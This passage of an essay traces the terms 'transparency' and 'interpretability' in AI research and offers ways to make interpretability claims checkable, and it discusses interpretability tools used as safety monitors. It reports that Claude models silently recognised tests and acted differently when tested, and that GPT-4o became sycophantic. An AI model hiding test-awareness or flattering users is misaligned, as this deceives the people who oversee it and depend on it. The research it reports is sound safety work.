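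| 2022 | | Hubinger names the levels of his tech tree with "transparency" (June); forum titles increasingly use only "interpretability" |
| 2024–2025 | The EU adopts the AI Act; California enacts SB 53 | Some alignment researchers still write "transparency" |

The GDPR, the ethics guidelines and the draft AI Act came early enough to cause a change around 2022, but the finished AI Act and the Californian law did not. The draft is the most plausible cause, because alignment researchers interested in policy could have read it in the year before the change. But Hubinger was still using "transparency" prominently more than a year after the draft was proposed, and Zou, Hendrycks and colleagues put the word in a paper's title in 2023.

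The dates fit even less well for machine learning in general. The ICML organisers held their workshop only two months after the EU adopted the GDPR, and they must have chosen the workshop's name some time before holding it. The law may therefore have driven alignment researchers away from "transparency" around 2022, but this is undocumented, and it does little to explain why other researchers chose "interpretability" earlier.

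### Other explanations

Researchers may have wanted to avoid confusion with disclosure in general rather than with legal duties. Larsson and Heintz list openness, as in open source, open data and open access, among the concepts closest to transparency. Computer scientists also used "transparency" for disclosure in their own work. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) covers research on documenting the purpose, contents and permitted uses of data sets, none of which requires looking inside a model. A safety researcher who wrote that a lab needed "more transparency" could therefore seem to be asking for published documents when she wanted better tools for examining networks. "Interpretability" didn't have this problem. This explanation makes sense and doesn't depend on the date of any law, but no first-hand testimony from researchers supports it either.

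The influence of Chris Olah and his colleagues is a better-supported explanation. Their work on language models attracted many newcomers, and by May 2022 the EA Forum's entry on interpretability named Olah and Anthropic before any other researcher or organisation. People who joined the field through this work would have learned to call it "interpretability" and had no need for a second word. Olah wanted the label "mechanistic" to distinguish his research from other interpretability research, and he mentions no legal reason in his account.

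The names of workshops and conference tracks probably also helped "interpretability" spread. Someone submitting a paper to a track called "Interpretability and Analysis" has a reason to put "interpretability" in the abstract, and students looking for related work will search for the same word. Names can keep either word in use, as the fairness conference's name has done for "transparency". But they also reflect what people already call their work, so they better explain why a word spreads than why people first chose it.

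Olah's influence and the names of events explain why "interpretability" spread, even if nobody disliked "transparency". Researchers who used the words interchangeably could have dropped "transparency" simply because "interpretability" had become the usual name for their work. Some may also have noticed that regulators used "transparency" differently, and been glad to have another word.

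## What goes wrong when the meanings are mixed, and how can a claim be made clear?

Researchers who wrote "interpretability" instead of "transparency" avoided confusion with disclosure, but readers could still take the word to mean either a property of models or a field of research. People who confuse the two may think that models have become understandable because the field has made progress, or that the field has failed because large models are still opaque.

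### When the field succeeds and the model stays opaque

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking the networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), complete accounts have proved difficult, and over the past year the team has turned to research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more tractable. Anthropic already uses them in its production monitors, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

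A newspaper could therefore correctly report that Anthropic uses interpretability to monitor its Claude models, but this wouldn't mean that Claude had become interpretable. In one respect it has become harder to follow. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which is one of the team's reasons for wanting tools for examining a model's internal workings.

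Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool of this type. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h, which is a list of numbers from inside the model at one point in its calculation, and describes it in words. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers, producing an estimate ĥ. Training rewards the pair when the estimate is close to the original. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) writes this goal as making

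cos(ĥ, h)

as large as possible. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers used the tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They confirmed the findings with other methods. An auditor can act on such a finding without knowing how the network formed the belief or how the belief affected its answer. The verbaliser is also a large language model, and nobody can follow its calculations either.

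Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Suppose a description says that the user is a nurse in Leeds who works nights. If the reconstructor can recover the activation from "nurse" and "nights", it may learn to ignore "Leeds", and the cosine will be high even if the model had no information about the city. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* therefore examines what this score indicates about each claim in a description.

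Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out that the score can also fail to distinguish descriptions that give a reader different information. In a simplified example with single numbers, one description fits activations of −1 and +1 equally often, while another fits 0 three times in four, and −2 and +2 one time in eight each. For both, the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so a score based on that error is the same. Lek and colleagues trained the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, which kept the descriptions informative while slowing the growth of unsupported claims.

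In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether such tools could reveal that a hint had misled a model, or that the model had silently made something up. Results on every test improved early in training, but some got worse with longer training.

Some recent research suggests that models are easier to understand than people thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of one language model that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a single unit's strongly positive or strongly negative outputs) have one main job. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on the thresholds chosen. Some readers went much further and described mechanistic interpretability as "all but solved". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but rejects that conclusion.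 He also warns against treating the 90% as a rise from 1.7%, because the 1.7% came from a 2023 project that measured something different.

If Cammarata is right, large models are more decomposable than most researchers believed. That wouldn't make them more simulatable, because someone who knew what every neuron does still couldn't work through billions of operations.

### When the model is opaque and the field is useful

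The opposite mistake is to dismiss the field because nobody can understand a large model as a whole. The Stanford researcher Christopher Potts collected such objections in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, for a meeting of interpretability researchers in August 2025. The most basic is that the best models will always be uninterpretable, or that any faithful explanation of them will be too complicated to use.

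Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on understanding those. The comparison is a good reason to keep trying, because researchers can rerun a network as often as they like and change any part of it, which biologists can rarely do with an animal. But it doesn't show that the resulting explanation would be short enough for anyone to use. The objection also applies only to explaining whole models. Biologists developed useful treatments long before they could explain a whole cell, and researchers may likewise be able to fix one fault in a network they mostly don't understand.

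Others object that the field hasn't improved any models, but Potts gives several counterexamples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used their method for inspecting image networks to find a more accurate one. More recently, researchers designed better language models after discovering the components that complete repeated patterns such as ABABA. Neither improvement required understanding the whole network. However, Potts also counts informal analysis and "heuristic experimentation" as interpretability work. A field defined that broadly could hardly be useless, so his specific examples are more convincing than his general conclusion.

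Potts considers the objection about safety the strongest, and admits he has no success story to answer it. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing its post-training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's internals to find or fix the problem. If Potts were responsible for assessing a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term, while investing in interpretability for when those tests began to fail.

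There are now better candidates for a success story. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda pointed to Anthropic's steering experiment, which exposed misbehaviour that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hadn't shown in ordinary tests. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is another candidate. In both cases, researchers learned something relevant to safety from a model's internals, though neither case shows that this prevented harm.

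Sceptics can make a stronger case from the field's own results. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how methods that had worked on very simple models failed on real ones in 2024 and 2025. Different teams got different results when they mapped the same model, and lie-detection attempts generally did no better than simpler techniques.

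### Could people do without the concept?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether anyone should ask for interpretability. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, her paper "Against Interpretability" (2020) argues that the concept is neither intuitively clear nor easy to put into practice. In her view, people mostly want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as fairness or privacy. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, report that she concludes people should pursue these goals without reference to interpretability, because they can describe the goals without mentioning it.

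This often works. One can test whether the invented arrest-prediction network treats men and women alike by changing "man" to "woman" and running it again, without knowing what its two middle units represent. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly holds that opacity in medical models is a problem only to the extent that it stops them from working for new patients or stops doctors from using them well. Even scientists who want to understand the world may not need to understand their model. Beisbart and Räz describe Emily Sullivan's argument that an opaque network for recognising melanoma can teach scientists about the disease, provided they have good evidence of how the network relates to it.

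Beisbart and Räz call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick". They suggest that interpretability may have value in itself, although they admit that people usually want to understand particular things they find worth studying. Their better reply is that interpretability may be an all-purpose means, like money. People can describe everything they want to buy without mentioning money, but they would be wrong to stop earning it. Similarly, someone who understands a lending model can check it for discrimination, guess where it will fail and explain its decisions, without a new method for each task.

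The best reply, however, is that Krishnan's advice works only for goals people can specify well enough to test. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that people often can't fully state what they want from a model. In the pneumonia project, nobody could have tested for the chest-pain pattern before thinking of it, and Caruana and colleagues found it by reading a model. Direct tests are also less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

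Krishnan is still right that "the model must be interpretable" is a poor requirement, because a developer can't tell from it what to do. Beisbart and Räz observe that people ask different questions about a model, but that whether a particular question has been answered is an objective matter. We can therefore ask anyone who calls a model interpretable which question they mean.

### Five questions for any claim

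1. What does someone understand: the whole model, one part of it, or one decision?
2. Who understands it?
3. What task can they do as a result?
4. How did anyone measure this?
5. What evidence is there that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually computes?

The answers should avoid the word "interpretability", because NIST uses it for the meaning of an output and most researchers don't. "Mechanistic" doesn't help much either, because it has four meanings.

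*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) comes close to answering all five. In the study, AI agents write short descriptions of what individual neurons do in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second AI model uses each description to predict whether the neuron will respond strongly to a passage, and it is right 95% of the time when the alternative is random text. To test faithfulness, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the language model's predictions worse, and then replaced its output with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the most damage that such a replacement could repair.

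These answers also limit the claim. The reader in these tests was an AI model, so people might do better or worse. Random text is an easy comparison, because a vague description may be enough to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one but not from a passage about Utah. The simulation results cover only strong responses.

Asking the same questions can turn vaguer sentences into checkable claims. The numbers in the examples below are invented, and anyone making such a claim would have to supply their own.

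Whether "linear models are interpretable" is true depends on the number of features, what they mean and what the reader wants to know. A checkable version is that, given the three-feature rent formula, at least 90% of tenants can work out within two minutes how the prediction would change if their flat were 2 km further from the centre. Researchers could test this by giving the formula to a few hundred tenants and recording their answers and times. It might be false, since only 62% of Slack and colleagues' volunteers correctly predicted a logistic regression model's output after a small change. To establish faithfulness, researchers would only have to check that the landlord uses the formula, because the formula is the model.

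**"The chatbot explains its decisions, so it is interpretable."** *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model's explanations of itself are questionably faithful, partly because they are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. For a chatbot that assesses loans, a clearer claim would be: "In at least 95% of 1,000 test applications where the chatbot gives low income as its reason for a refusal and names the income it would accept, entering that income and changing nothing else reverses the decision." The tester should run each application several times before and after the change, because the chatbot's answers can vary. Success would show that income affects the decision and that the figure is useful to applicants. It wouldn't rule out that the chatbot also used something it never mentioned, such as the applicant's address, so the tester would have to vary that separately.

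**"We can now read the model's thoughts."** Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language announcement, is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". A narrower claim would be: "Using the tool's descriptions, trained auditors correctly identify 90 of 100 transcripts in which the model recognised a test, and wrongly flag at most 5 of 100 in which it did not." To score the auditors, researchers need to know the right answers without relying on the tool. They could, for example, train a model to recognise tests by a secret sign, then check that suppressing the related internal activity changes its behaviour. They should also give a second group of auditors only the transcripts, to check whether the descriptions improve accuracy.
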